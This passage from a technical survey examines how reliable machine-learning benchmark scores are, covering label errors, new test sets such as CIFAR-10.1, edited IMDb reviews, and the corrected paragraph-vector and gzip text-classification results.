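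The accuracy ceiling is higher for the IMDb reviews. If a perfect reader were marked wrong on all 183 reviews with an agreed correction in the second check and on half of the 358 without a majority, it would score about 98.6%. XLNet scored 96.80%, so wrong or disputed labels can't explain all of its mistakes.

In *LlamBERT*, Csanády, Muzsai and colleagues (2024) report that their best model, a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, scored 96.68% on IMDb, with 830 errors. They had people judge a random sample of 100 of these reviews without seeing the official labels, with "mixed or neutral" as a third option. The people agreed with the model on 39 reviews and with the official label on 32, and called 29 mixed or neutral.

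Csanády and colleagues conclude that the model is closer to human opinion than the labels are, but a difference of 39 to 32 could easily be chance. The more useful result is that people agreed with the official label in only about a third of the cases. If the sample is typical, about 270 of the model's counted errors were clear mistakes, or 1.1% of the test set. The model may also have made mistakes that were counted as correct because the label was wrong too.

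There is no good estimate of the accuracy a perfect reader would score on AG News. For roughly 10% of items, no annotator chose the official label. If all of those labels were wrong, a perfect reader would score about 90%, and XLNet, with an error rate of 4.45%, would have to reproduce more than half of the wrong labels. The real share of wrong labels is probably lower, because the annotators also made mistakes.

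### Relabelling in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has found similar problems in other benchmarks. *Revising RVL-CDIP* (Larson, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) reports many label errors in RVL-CDIP, a popular benchmark for document classifiers, and overlap between its training and test sets.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used the answers of 114 models to find suspect labels in seven benchmarks. The theory comes from exam design, where better candidates are more likely to answer a sound question correctly. If they do worse on a question than weaker ones, its answer key may be wrong. Of the items the method flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the others.

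Land traces the errors to mechanical labelling rules, mistakes copied from older datasets and questions with more than one defensible answer. All three causes are relevant here because the IMDb labels follow mechanically from star ratings, AG News took its labels from a search engine, and many news items fit two topics.

A language model can give a sensible answer and still be marked wrong. In an example from *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025), a language model called the text "i will be" neutral, but the official label is "positive".

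*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) measured how much such disagreements affect scores on the task of deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. The researchers kept each system's predictions for 4,861 items fixed and scored them against the original labels and two successive corrections. The last correction, by lexicographers, raised the scores of language models by 1.7 to 3.8 points, but raised those of systems trained for the task by only 0.3 to 0.7 points.

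Corrected labels can still contain mistakes, and *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found some inconsistency even after revising its benchmarks. Rescoring models on corrected labels would still be useful for AG News, where zero-shot models trail fine-tuned ones by several points. If experts corrected the test labels without seeing any model's predictions, the change in this gap would show how much of it comes from how the articles were originally filed.

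## New and edited test sets

Even with perfect labels, a test score measures a model only on the examples in the test set, and the model may do worse on others of the same kind. Researchers have checked this by collecting new test examples in the same way as the old ones and by editing existing examples so that the right answer changes.

### A second test set for CIFAR-10

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected about 2,000 new photographs for CIFAR-10. Their test set is called CIFAR-10.1. They followed Krizhevsky's original procedure as closely as they could:

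1. They looked up every CIFAR-10 picture in Tiny Images to find the search word it came from, and kept the 25 most common words for each class. These words cover more than 95% of the dataset. The most common one for aeroplanes is "stealth bomber", so a new set full of airliners would have been a different test.
2. One researcher took the role of the student labellers. For each word, this person looked through the pictures already in CIFAR-10, then chose suitable new ones from Tiny Images using the original instruction sheet. This gave about 9,000 candidates.
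3. A second researcher removed pictures that were unclear or broke the instructions.
4. They drew the final set at random, giving each search word the same share as in CIFAR-10.
5. They removed near-duplicates, including any new picture that closely resembled one in the original dataset.

They ran no classifiers on the new pictures until the set was complete, so no model's results could influence the selection.

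All 30 models in the first study did worse on the new photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, added newer models and found drops of 3 to 15 percentage points. The table shows some of their results:

| Model | Original test set | CIFAR-10.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random filters with a linear classifier | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
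| Early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| VGG with 15 layers | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| Wide residual network | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| Shake-Shake network with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |

The ranking hardly changed, and a straight line describes the relation between the two scores well:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

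A model that scores 90% on the original test set should therefore score about 79.4% on the new one, and a model that scores 95% should score about 87.9%, so a gain of 5 points on the original set corresponds to a gain of about 8.5 points on the new one.

The newer, more accurate models lost fewer percentage points of accuracy on the new photographs, but their error rates grew by a larger factor, so whether they cope better depends on the measure. PyramidNet's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the early convolutional network's roughly doubled, from 11.5% to 22.5%.

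### Overfitting or harder photographs

The main worry behind the study was adaptive overfitting, the inflated scores that result from choosing methods by their results on the same test set. Another possible cause of the drop is distribution shift, a difference between the old and new kinds of photographs. Recht and colleagues separate the two by splitting the drop into three parts:

S − S′ = (S − A) + (A − B) + (B − S′)

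S and S′ are a model's scores on the old and new test sets. A is the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of photographs like the old ones, and B is the same for photographs like the new ones. The drop in score, S − S′, is the sum of S − A, which includes any adaptive overfitting, A − B, which is the effect of distribution shift, and B − S′, which is chance variation in the new sample. With 2,000 photographs, chance accounts for little more than one percentage point either way.

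Nobody can measure A or B directly, but comparing many models gives indirect evidence. Later models had a larger lead over earlier ones on new photographs than on the original CIFAR-10 test set. PyramidNet with AutoAugment, for example, was 5.4 points ahead of VGG on the old test set and 10.6 points ahead on the new one. Adaptive overfitting should have made the lead shrink, because the designers of later models knew what had already worked on the old test set, and so their scores on it should have been the most inflated.

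Even tiny improvements on the old test set could carry over to the new one. Cutout, an augmentation that blanks out part of each training image, improved one Shake-Shake network by 0.12 points on the old set and by about 1.5 points on the new one.

A simple model from the 2019 paper shows how harder photographs could produce this pattern. It gives each classifier a skill s and each photograph a difficulty t, and assumes that the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − t). The function Φ turns any number into a probability, using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. If the difficulties also follow a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

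Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

If the new photographs are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, the number inside Φ should fall by the same amount for every classifier. VGG's drop from 93.0% to 84.9% corresponds to a fall of 0.44. Applying the same fall to other rows of the table predicts 73.2% for the random filters, 77.5% for the early convolutional network and 95.6% for PyramidNet. Their actual scores were 73.1%, 77.5% and 95.5%.

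A uniform increase in difficulty therefore accounts for most of the pattern, including the smaller drops of the best models, without assuming that these models handle unfamiliar pictures better. Recht and colleagues offer this explanation only as an illustration, and other assumptions could fit the data as well.

They also tested several other explanations:

- **Near-duplicates:** repeated pictures in the original test set explain at most one point of the drop.
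- **Settings:** searching for better settings for a VGG network raised its score on the new photographs only from 85.3% to 85.8%.
- **Missing training examples:** adding half of the new photographs to the training set raised a VGG network's accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to 85.1% in one trial and 85.4% in another. About 1,000 extra pictures among 50,000 may have been too few to matter.
- **A visible difference:** networks trained to tell old photographs from new ones were right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

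The new photographs were apparently no harder for people. Nine graduate students classified the 5% of each test set that was hardest for the models, without knowing which set a photograph came from. They averaged 77% on the old photographs and 78% on the new ones. The study was small and covered only these hard photographs, so it is weak evidence about the test sets as a whole.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive overfitting could have raised every model's original score by about the same amount. This would leave the ranking intact and would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a harder test set. To rule it out, they would need photographs that Krizhevsky's team had collected in 2009 and kept secret, and they know of none.

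### How the selection of pictures changes scores

The 2019 paper's stronger evidence for distribution shift comes from ImageNet. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw grids of pictures and marked those that showed a given class. The share of workers who marked a picture is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues used these frequencies to build three test sets from the same pool of candidates, and removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand.

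| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies in the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing only the strictness of the selection changed accuracy by about 14 points. A slightly different standard for a clear picture could therefore explain the drop on CIFAR-10.1, where one researcher chose the candidates and another reviewed them.

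The 11.8-point drop on the first of these sets is puzzling, because its pictures had about the same selection frequency as the originals. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces most of the drop to measurement noise. It compares the problem to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips thousands of fair coins ten times each, a few will land heads every time and look rigged, but further flips would show that they are fair.

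For the new ImageNet test set, about ten workers judged each candidate picture, and some unclear pictures got high selection frequencies by luck. The original pictures had already passed a strict selection, so fewer of them owed their selection frequency to luck. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the accuracy drop remained unexplained, so adaptive overfitting could account for much less of the drop on ImageNet. The correction does not apply directly to CIFAR-10.1, which was not built by matching selection frequencies.

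A second new test set, CIFAR-10.2, also comes from Tiny Images but had different annotators, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). *Deephys* (2023) reports that performance is 10% lower on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10, and finds many mislabelled and difficult pictures among those that models confuse. Mistakes in the new labels can therefore cause part of a drop in performance on a new test set.

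CIFAR-100 seems to have no counterpart to either set, and the withdrawal of Tiny Images now makes it harder to build one. The nearest substitute is ciFAIR-100. ResNet-110 did about ten points worse on its replacement photographs than on the original photographs that had no duplicates. That gap is similar to ResNet-110's drop on CIFAR-10.1, so CIFAR-100 scores may be as sensitive to the choice of pictures as CIFAR-10 scores.

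### Contests with a hidden test set

Researchers can use data from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, to study adaptive overfitting without much distribution shift. Kaggle divides each contest's test set into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for both, but they see only their public score until the contest ends. They can therefore overfit to the public part in a way they can't to the private part. The division is usually random, so both parts contain the same kind of data.

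*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It focused on the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In 33 of these, the two scores rose together and stayed close to equal. The exception was a contest on detecting surfaces with a robot. Its organisers confirmed that the public and private parts of the test set were not comparable.

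Roelofs and colleagues examined the top 10% of submissions separately, since these had probably been tuned most and should show the most overfitting. In two of the four largest contests, public and private scores differed by about one point, and in one of these the private scores were higher. Larger gaps appeared in contests with very little test data, such as one with only 90 examples in the public part and one with brain recordings from only seven people.

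Many gaps were still larger than a simple model of chance predicts, especially among the top submissions. Slight overfitting may explain some of this. But with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a negligible difference is statistically detectable, and the chance model assumes that similar submissions are independent.

Other evidence from Kaggle is less reassuring. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) cites numerous forum posts by contestants whose public scores were inflated. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and private scores generally move together but can differ considerably, and it identifies contests with large average gaps. Kaggle contestants also know that the private score decides the winner, which gives them a reason not to tune too closely to the public one. CIFAR-100 researchers have no such hidden test and have used the same photographs for far longer than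 a contest lasts.

Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why repeated testing does so little harm. One is that researchers may in effect follow Blum and Hardt's proposed leaderboard rule, which counts a new score only if it clearly beats the best so far. The other is that most models come from similar training methods and make similar mistakes, so there are few lucky exceptions to pick. Their results don't favour either explanation.

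Roelofs and colleagues conclude that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than reusing a test set. Their conclusion is convincing when methods differ by several points. But they call effects under one point "small", and the leading CIFAR-100 methods that use no outside data are often only a few tenths of a point apart. Overfitting too slight to matter in a Kaggle contest could still change which of these methods ranks first.

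### Reviews edited to reverse their meaning

A new test set from the same source can repeat the old set's patterns. If horror films tend to get bad reviews on IMDb, they will in the new set too, and a model can keep scoring well by treating "horror" as a sign of a bad review. Changing the opinion in a review while keeping the genre removes this advantage.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) left out the longest 20% of IMDb reviews and paid Mechanical Turk workers to edit 2,500 of the rest. The workers had to reverse each review's sentiment, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The researchers inspected every edited review and rejected about 2%. They used 1,707 pairs of original and edited reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

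An invented pair shows the idea:

| Version | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | My brother and I watched this low-budget horror film on Sunday. The plot is a muddle, the jokes fall flat, and two hours felt like four. | Negative |
| Edited | My brother and I watched this low-budget horror film on Sunday. The plot is a treat, the jokes all land, and two hours felt like one. | Positive |

Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on original reviews and tested them on both original and edited reviews. One was a linear SVM that used weighted word counts.

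| Classifier | Original training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 1,707 | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Linear SVM | about 19,000 | 87.8% | 60.9% |
| BERT | 1,707 | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT | about 19,000 | 93.2% | 88.3% |

A classifier that ignored the edits would score only 20%, because it would repeat its old prediction for every review and be right only on those it had originally got wrong. The SVM's score of 51.0%, which Kaushik and colleagues compare to random guessing, therefore shows that it changed its prediction for many of the edited reviews. Often, though, the few changed words did not outweigh the text the editor left alone.

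Some of the remaining words push the SVM's total toward the wrong label. The SVM had learned to count "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror", "script" and "minutes" as signs of a negative one. Kaushik and colleagues also removed from the training reviews the passages that the workers had changed. An SVM trained on what was left still classified 57.8% of the complete original reviews correctly, so the unedited text contained some clues to the label. BERT's accuracy dropped to 49.2% with the same training text.

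BERT was much less affected by the edits, perhaps because it was pretrained on far more than film reviews. It may also use word order to recognise changes such as an added "not" or a sarcastic aside.

### Edits by experts

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers make the edits. A contrast set is a test example and one or more slightly changed versions of it, which usually have a different right answer. They made such sets for ten language datasets, including the IMDb reviews. Three people spent about 70 hours editing and checking the same 488 test reviews that Kaushik and colleagues had used, plus 100 validation reviews.

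BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones. To find out whether the edited reviews were harder or less clear, researchers who had not written them classified at least 100 reviews in both versions. They scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits, so the difficulty had hardly changed for people.

Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model classifies every version correctly. For BERT on the IMDb reviews, it was 77.8%. Given BERT's accuracies of 93.8% and 84.2%, the lowest possible consistency is about 78%; the small discrepancy is probably due to rounding. BERT therefore almost never misclassified both versions of a review. In about 22% of the pairs, it gave both versions the same label despite the edit.

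The IMDb result was one of the better ones among the ten datasets, and Gardner and colleagues concluded that existing models already handled the IMDb edits relatively well. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, the model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. A program that analyses sentence structure had a consistency of only 17.3% on the grammatical ambiguity the researchers tested.

The experts' edits seem to have been harder than the workers'. The BERT model trained on about 19,000 reviews lost 4.9 points of accuracy on the workers' versions, while one with the same design and training data lost 9.6 points on the experts'. But each accuracy was measured on only 488 reviews and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could explain much of the difference.

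Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can show that a model has not learned the task properly, but a model that passes may still fail on changes nobody thought to make.

### The editors' habits

Edited reviews have their own patterns. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to distinguish them from the originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When workers turned a negative review into a positive one, the words they added most often included "great", "good", "best" and "amazing". An SVM trained only on edited reviews scored 91.2% on other edited reviews but 58.3% on originals, probably because the workers relied on a few obvious words.

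There are also many ways to reverse a review's sentiment. Two workers usually edited the same review, and the places where they replaced or inserted words overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by less in longer reviews. A score on edited reviews therefore depends partly on which edits a worker made.

### Training on edited reviews

Kaushik and colleagues also used the edited reviews for training, in the hope that models would stop relying on irrelevant words. If "horror" occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, a classifier has no reason to give it much weight. The table compares BERT trained on about 3,400 original reviews with BERT trained on the same number of reviews, half of them edited:

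| Test data | Originals only | Originals and edits |
|---|---|---|
| Original IMDb reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited IMDb reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The mixture lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews but raised it on reviews and posts from other websites. The mixture gave the better result in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of classifier and these three outside sources. The exception was ELMo, an earlier pretrained language model, which scored 78.4% on the Amazon reviews with the mixture and 79.1% without it.

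The improvement on edited reviews is less impressive than it looks, since the same group of workers wrote both the training and test edits. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) examines whether such gains come from having both versions of a review or mainly from the distinctive language of the edits. The results from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are better evidence of a real benefit because the workers did not write those texts. Even on those texts, the edits may have helped mainly by adding general words of praise and blame, which apply to kitchen appliances as well as to films.

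Each edit also took about five minutes and cost $0.65, while the labels of ordinary IMDb reviews are free. Training BERT on about 19,000 original reviews raised its accuracy on original reviews to 93.2%. Adding the 1,707 edited reviews to the training set left that figure unchanged but raised accuracy on edited reviews from 88.3% to 93.9%. For naive Bayes, the simplest classifier, the same addition raised accuracy on edited reviews only from 42.8% to 48.4%.

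Later work has looked for cheaper or more varied edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) generates training texts automatically and allows larger changes than the workers could make. It tests on both the workers' and the experts' edited reviews.

BERT was released in 2018, so these accuracies are a poor guide to how language models from 2025 and 2026 would perform. Zero-shot models have less opportunity to learn that horror films get bad ratings on IMDb, so they would probably lose fewer points than BERT on the edited reviews. But a high score would be harder to interpret, because both collections of edits are public and could be in the models' pretraining data.

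## Two published scores that later checks rejected

A score can be wrong even when the test examples are sound, because researchers can make mistakes in training or scoring a model. This happened with a 2014 result on the IMDb reviews and a 2022 result on AG News. Neither score looked suspicious, since each was close to what other good methods had achieved on the same dataset. But both datasets were available for anyone to download, and people who repeated the tests on the same examples got lower scores.

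### Paragraph vectors on the IMDb reviews

Quoc Le and Tomas Mikolov of Google introduced paragraph vectors in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents*. The method represents a text of any length as a fixed-length list of numbers. They hoped this list would keep the order of nearby words and the similarity between words such as "powerful" and "strong", which word counts lose.

On the IMDb reviews, the method worked as follows:

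1. Every word and every review starts with its own random vector of 400 numbers.
2. The program moves along each of the 75,000 training reviews, including the 50,000 without labels. At each position, it uses the review's vector and the vectors of the previous nine words to predict the next word.
3. After each prediction, it adjusts the vectors to make the right word more likely. All reviews share the word vectors, but each review's own vector changes only when the program works on that review. It therefore comes to hold what the nine words leave out, such as the subject.
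4. A small neural network learns to predict the label from the vectors of the 25,000 labelled reviews.
5. For a test review, the program freezes everything it has learned and fits only a vector for the new review, which then goes to the neural network.

Le and Mikolov joined each vector to a second one, trained to predict the review's words without using neighbouring words. The first kind of vector alone had an error rate of 7.63%, and the combination lowered it to 7.42%. The best earlier method, the word-pair classifier NBSVM, had an error rate of 8.78%. The combination therefore made 340 fewer mistakes than NBSVM on 25,000 reviews, far too many to be chance.

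Seven months later, in *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*, Mesnil, Mikolov and colleagues (2014) reported that their own run of the method reached 88.73% accuracy. This was nearly four points below the original 92.58% and slightly below the 88.89% that Maas and colleagues reported in 2011. Mikolov also co-wrote the original paper, so the lower score is hard to attribute to outsiders misunderstanding the method.

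To try to close the gap, the team followed Le's suggestion and changed how the program calculates word probabilities. They replaced negative sampling, which compares the right word with a few random ones, with hierarchical softmax, which reaches each word through a series of two-way choices. In a footnote, they report that this produced 92.6%, but "only when the training and test data are not shuffled", and conclude, "we consider this result to be invalid."

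Shuffling changes the order of the reviews but not their text. A method that classifies each review by its content should score about the same in any order, so a gain that disappears after shuffling must come from the order.

Mesnil and colleagues do not explain how the order helped, but the training procedure suggests an answer. The dataset keeps positive and negative reviews in separate folders, so an unshuffled list contains long runs of reviews with the same label. The word vectors and other shared weights keep changing as the program works through the list. Reviews processed at about the same time are therefore fitted to similar weights, and their vectors may carry a trace of when they were processed. If all the positive reviews come first, this trace reveals the label.

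Test reviews could pick up the same trace if the program processed them along with the others. *Efficient Vector Representation for Documents through Corruption* (2017) reports that the 2014 rerun did this, learning its vectors from all the available reviews, including the test set. Le and Mikolov describe a safer procedure, in which the shared weights are fixed before the test reviews are processed, so it is not certain that the trace explains their own 7.42%. The rerun did not reach that score on shuffled data, even with Le's advice.

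Paragraph vectors were still of some use. NBSVM with three-word sequences scored 91.87% in the rerun, and combining it with paragraph vectors raised this to 92.39%. Adding a third method, which compares how likely a review is under a language model of positive reviews and one of negative reviews, raised the score to 92.57%. This is about what the 2014 paper had reported for paragraph vectors alone.

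Another rejected IMDb score came from Thongtan and Phienthrakul, who in 2019 reported 97.42% accuracy for a linear classifier that combined document vectors with weighted word sequences. This was higher than XLNet's 96.80%, although the method was trained only on IMDb reviews. *The Document Vectors Using Cosine Similarity Revisited* (2022) examined why the method did so well and found an error in the evaluation. The corrected accuracy is 93.68%, or about 935 fewer correct answers than reported. The method did outperform RoBERTa when only 10 or 20 labelled reviews were available.

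### Classifying news with a file compressor

The AG News case began with *Less is More* (2022), in which Jiang, Yang and colleagues proposed classifying texts with gzip, a common file-compression program. They published a revised version in 2023 as *"Low-Resource" Text Classification*.

Gzip saves space by replacing a repeated string with a short reference to its earlier occurrence. If two texts have many strings in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them alone. The normalised compression distance turns this into a number:

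NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − S) / L

Here C(xy) is the compressed length, in bytes, of the two texts joined. S is the smaller of the two texts' separate compressed lengths, and L is the larger. The numerator is the extra space the joined text needs beyond S, and dividing by L makes long and short texts comparable. The distance is near 0 for identical texts and near 1 for texts with nothing in common.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the idea with two news items about a tiny flying robot from Japan and one about the swimmer Michael Phelps. Suppose the first robot item compresses to 100 bytes, the second to 90 and the Phelps item to 95. The two robot items share words such as "flying", "robot" and "Japan", so together they might take 145 bytes, while the first robot item and the Phelps item take 180. The distances are then

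robot and robot: (145 − 90) / 100 = 0.55

robot and Phelps: (180 − 95) / 100 = 0.85

The distances are meaningful only in comparison with each other. Raschka (2023) used gzip to compress two toy texts, "hello world" (31 bytes compressed) and "some text some text some text" (33 bytes). Joined and compressed together, they take 43 bytes, a distance of only 0.36, although they have no words in common. Gzip adds about 20 bytes to every file, which makes very short texts look more alike than they are.

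To classify a test item, the program calculates its distance to every training item, finds the k closest, and predicts the most common label among them. If k is 3 and the closest items are two World items and one Business item, the prediction is World. The procedure needs no training, but AG News requires 912 million distances (7,600 test items × 120,000 training items). Sinai (2023), who wrote a new version of the program, needed 3 hours and 13 minutes to calculate them.

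Jiang and colleagues reported that their gzip method scored 93.7% accuracy on AG News, third among the 14 methods they compared, while fine-tuned BERT scored 94.4%. They also reported that it beat BERT on all five datasets unlike BERT's pretraining data, four of which were in African or Philippine languages. The paper included the whole method in 14 lines of Python, and within days of its publication in July 2023, more than 1,500 people had bookmarked the code on GitHub.

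The word-count baseline in the same table should have raised doubts, because it scored only 89.8% and Zhang and colleagues had reached 92.36% with weighted word sequences in 2015. Sinai later got 92.1% using word counts and the same kind of linear classifier as Jiang and colleagues. Even 93.7% would have been a modest improvement on Sinai's baseline.

### Two neighbours, two chances

Ken Schutte, who examined the published code, first noticed that Jiang and colleagues had used two neighbours throughout. *Low-Resource Text Classification* (Ericsson, 2023) summarises his argument that this is an odd choice. If both neighbours have the same label, the second adds nothing, and if their labels differ, the vote is tied and the closer neighbour usually decides it. Either way, the result is the same as with one neighbour.

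The code instead counted a tied prediction as correct if any of the labels tied for first place matched the official label. When two neighbours disagreed, the method therefore had two chances to be right. A program that picked two topics at random for each AG News item would score about 44% under this rule instead of 25%. On a dataset with two classes, the rule would count every tie as correct, because one of the two labels has to be right.

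Sinai's rerun shows how much this mattered on AG News:

| Labels of the two nearest neighbours | Test items | Correct in the published scoring | Correct with ties broken at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 6,003 | 6,003 | 6,003 |
| One right, one wrong | 1,117 | 1,117 | 558.5 |
| Different, both wrong | 136 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, both wrong | 344 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | | 93.7% | 86.3% |

Schutte's own rerun, *Reimplentation of npc_gzip of gzip + knn*, gives the same two accuracies and 87.6% with a single neighbour. At 86.3%, gzip would have ranked eleventh of the 14 methods instead of third.

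Using more neighbours improves gzip's results slightly. Schutte's best result was 89.8%, and Sinai reached 90.0% with ten neighbours and a different rule for ties. Both tried many values of k on the test set, so these figures are slightly optimistic. They would move gzip up to about eighth place, still behind a linear classifier on word counts that Sinai trained in less than two minutes.

Most of the ties were between Business and Sci/Tech. Sinai gives examples about AOL, Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft and Intel, where the official label could easily have been the other one. The faulty rule therefore counted gzip as correct on the items where the boundary between topics is least clear, while BERT and the other methods were scored on a single answer.

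The 14 lines of code printed in the paper did not contain the fault. They break ties by choosing the label with the lowest number, which is arbitrary but does not use the correct answer. Raschka ran this version on R8, a set of Reuters news stories in eight classes, and got 88.9%. Breaking ties with the closer neighbour's label gave 91.3%, and the published score was 95.4%. A reader could have found the mismatch using only the paper, but needed the full code to explain it.

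The main author replied to the criticism on the project's GitHub page, and Sinai describes the authors as defending the scoring method. Top-2 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if either of a model's two best guesses is right, is a recognised measure. But Sinai's main objection is that the other methods in the table did not get a second guess, and defending the measure does not address that. The code also had an option to break ties at random, but Jiang and colleagues did not use it for the published results.

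### Test texts in the training data

Schutte then checked the paper's 12 datasets for test texts that also occurred in the training set. AG News had no exact copies, but the test and training sets of DengueFilipino, a collection of short Filipino texts related to dengue fever, were identical. A bug in the script that loaded the data from Hugging Face had caused this, and the maintainers fixed it after selfhwa reported it in *Test data split maybe wrong?*.

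The table shows the five datasets on which gzip supposedly beat BERT. The overlap is the share of distinct test texts that also occur in the training set.

| Dataset | Overlap | Gzip, published | Gzip, one neighbour | BERT, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DengueFilipino | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| KirundiNews | 90.4% | 90.5% | 85.8% | 87.9% |
| KinyarwandaNews | 23.8% | 89.1% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
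| SwahiliNews | 0.5% | 92.7% | 85.0% | 89.7% |
| SogouNews | 0% | 97.5% | 95.1% | 95.2% |

With one neighbour, gzip beats BERT only on DengueFilipino, and that lead is meaningless because the nearest neighbour of a test text is the text itself. The two methods are almost level on KinyarwandaNews and SogouNews, which is still a respectable result for a file compressor, but the claim that gzip beat BERT on all five datasets does not hold.

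Raschka points out that the overlap more or less affects all the methods in the comparison, since BERT trained on the same copies. But a nearest-neighbour method can use the copies more easily, because it keeps every training text and looks for the closest one, while BERT must have memorised the text during fine-tuning.

### Plain word overlap

The corrected scores left open whether compression has any advantage over simpler ways of comparing texts. Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, replaced gzip with a measure of shared words. The program converts both texts to lower case, drops words of three letters or fewer and calculates

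distance = 1 − (words in both texts) / (words in either text)

If one headline has six such words, another has five, and they share three, the two headlines contain eight different words, so the distance is 1 − 3/8, or 0.625. The rest of the method stays the same.

When two labels tie, a random choice between them is right half the time. Opitz therefore corrected the published scores by averaging the accuracy with all ties counted as correct and the accuracy with all ties counted as wrong. For AG News, these are 93.7% and 79.0%, and their average is the same 86.3% that Sinai and Schutte found.

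On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts on 20 topics, the results were:

| Method | Published scoring | Fair tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Gzip | 0.685 | 0.563 |
| Word overlap | 0.704 | 0.578 |

The drop is larger than on AG News because ties were more common. For about a quarter of the posts, exactly one of the two neighbours had the right label. The faulty scoring raised the results for word overlap as much as those for gzip, so the fault was unrelated to compression.

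With fair tie-breaking, word overlap averaged 0.744 and gzip 0.730 across seven datasets, excluding DengueFilipino. Gzip did slightly better on KinyarwandaNews and SwahiliNews. Opitz also trained a linear classifier on weighted word counts, which averaged 0.878 on the same datasets, almost the same as BERT's 0.881. The linear classifier's lead over word overlap is much larger than word overlap's lead over gzip, and it comes from learning which words matter.

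The advantage that Jiang and colleagues reported with few labelled examples also shrank. With 100 training items per class, they reported 75.2% accuracy for gzip on AG News. Opitz got 54.9% with two neighbours and fair tie-breaking, and 59.9% with one neighbour. Word overlap scored 58.1% and 61.1% in the same two settings, and took 8 seconds compared with 245 for gzip. The trained linear classifier scored 78.7%. The two studies drew different training items, but the scoring fault probably explains most of the difference between their gzip results.

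### What is left of the gzip result

The nearest-neighbour method still classifies 87.6% of AG News items correctly without any training. For about seven items in eight, then, the training item with the most similar wording has the same topic. This is about as accurate as the large character network of 2015, which scored 87.18%, and GPT-4o, which scored 88.00% zero-shot, although GPT-4o did not have 120,000 labelled items to consult. Text length alone does not explain the result, since the method scored only 27.5%, barely better than guessing, when Jiang and colleagues gave it just the length of each item.

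Shared words are therefore a strong clue to an AG News article's topic. A report with the words "quarterback" and "touchdown" is about sport, and how its sentences fit together rarely matters. But part of the score may come from articles whose nearest neighbour is another site's report of the same event, which Schutte's check for exact copies would have missed.

On the IMDb reviews, by contrast, gzip scored well below a linear classifier on word counts. Raschka tested gzip with 35,000 training reviews and 10,000 test reviews, using the closer neighbour to break ties, and got 71.9%. The linear classifier had scored 89.9% in Raschka's earlier work. Sinai found a similar gap on two-class Amazon reviews, with 79.4% for gzip and 89.6% for the linear classifier. A positive and a negative review of war films may share dozens of words about soldiers and battles. The linear classifier can learn to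 ignore those words and give more weight to "dull", but gzip saves the same space on any repeated string of the same length, whether or not it expresses an opinion.

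## When scores near the ceiling stop separating models

Even when researchers train and score every model correctly, a ranking means little if the gaps between the scores are smaller than the test can measure. Akhtar and colleagues consider a benchmark saturated only when the top models' scores are both statistically similar and close to the benchmark's ceiling. The true ceiling is usually unknown, so they use the highest score any model has reached.

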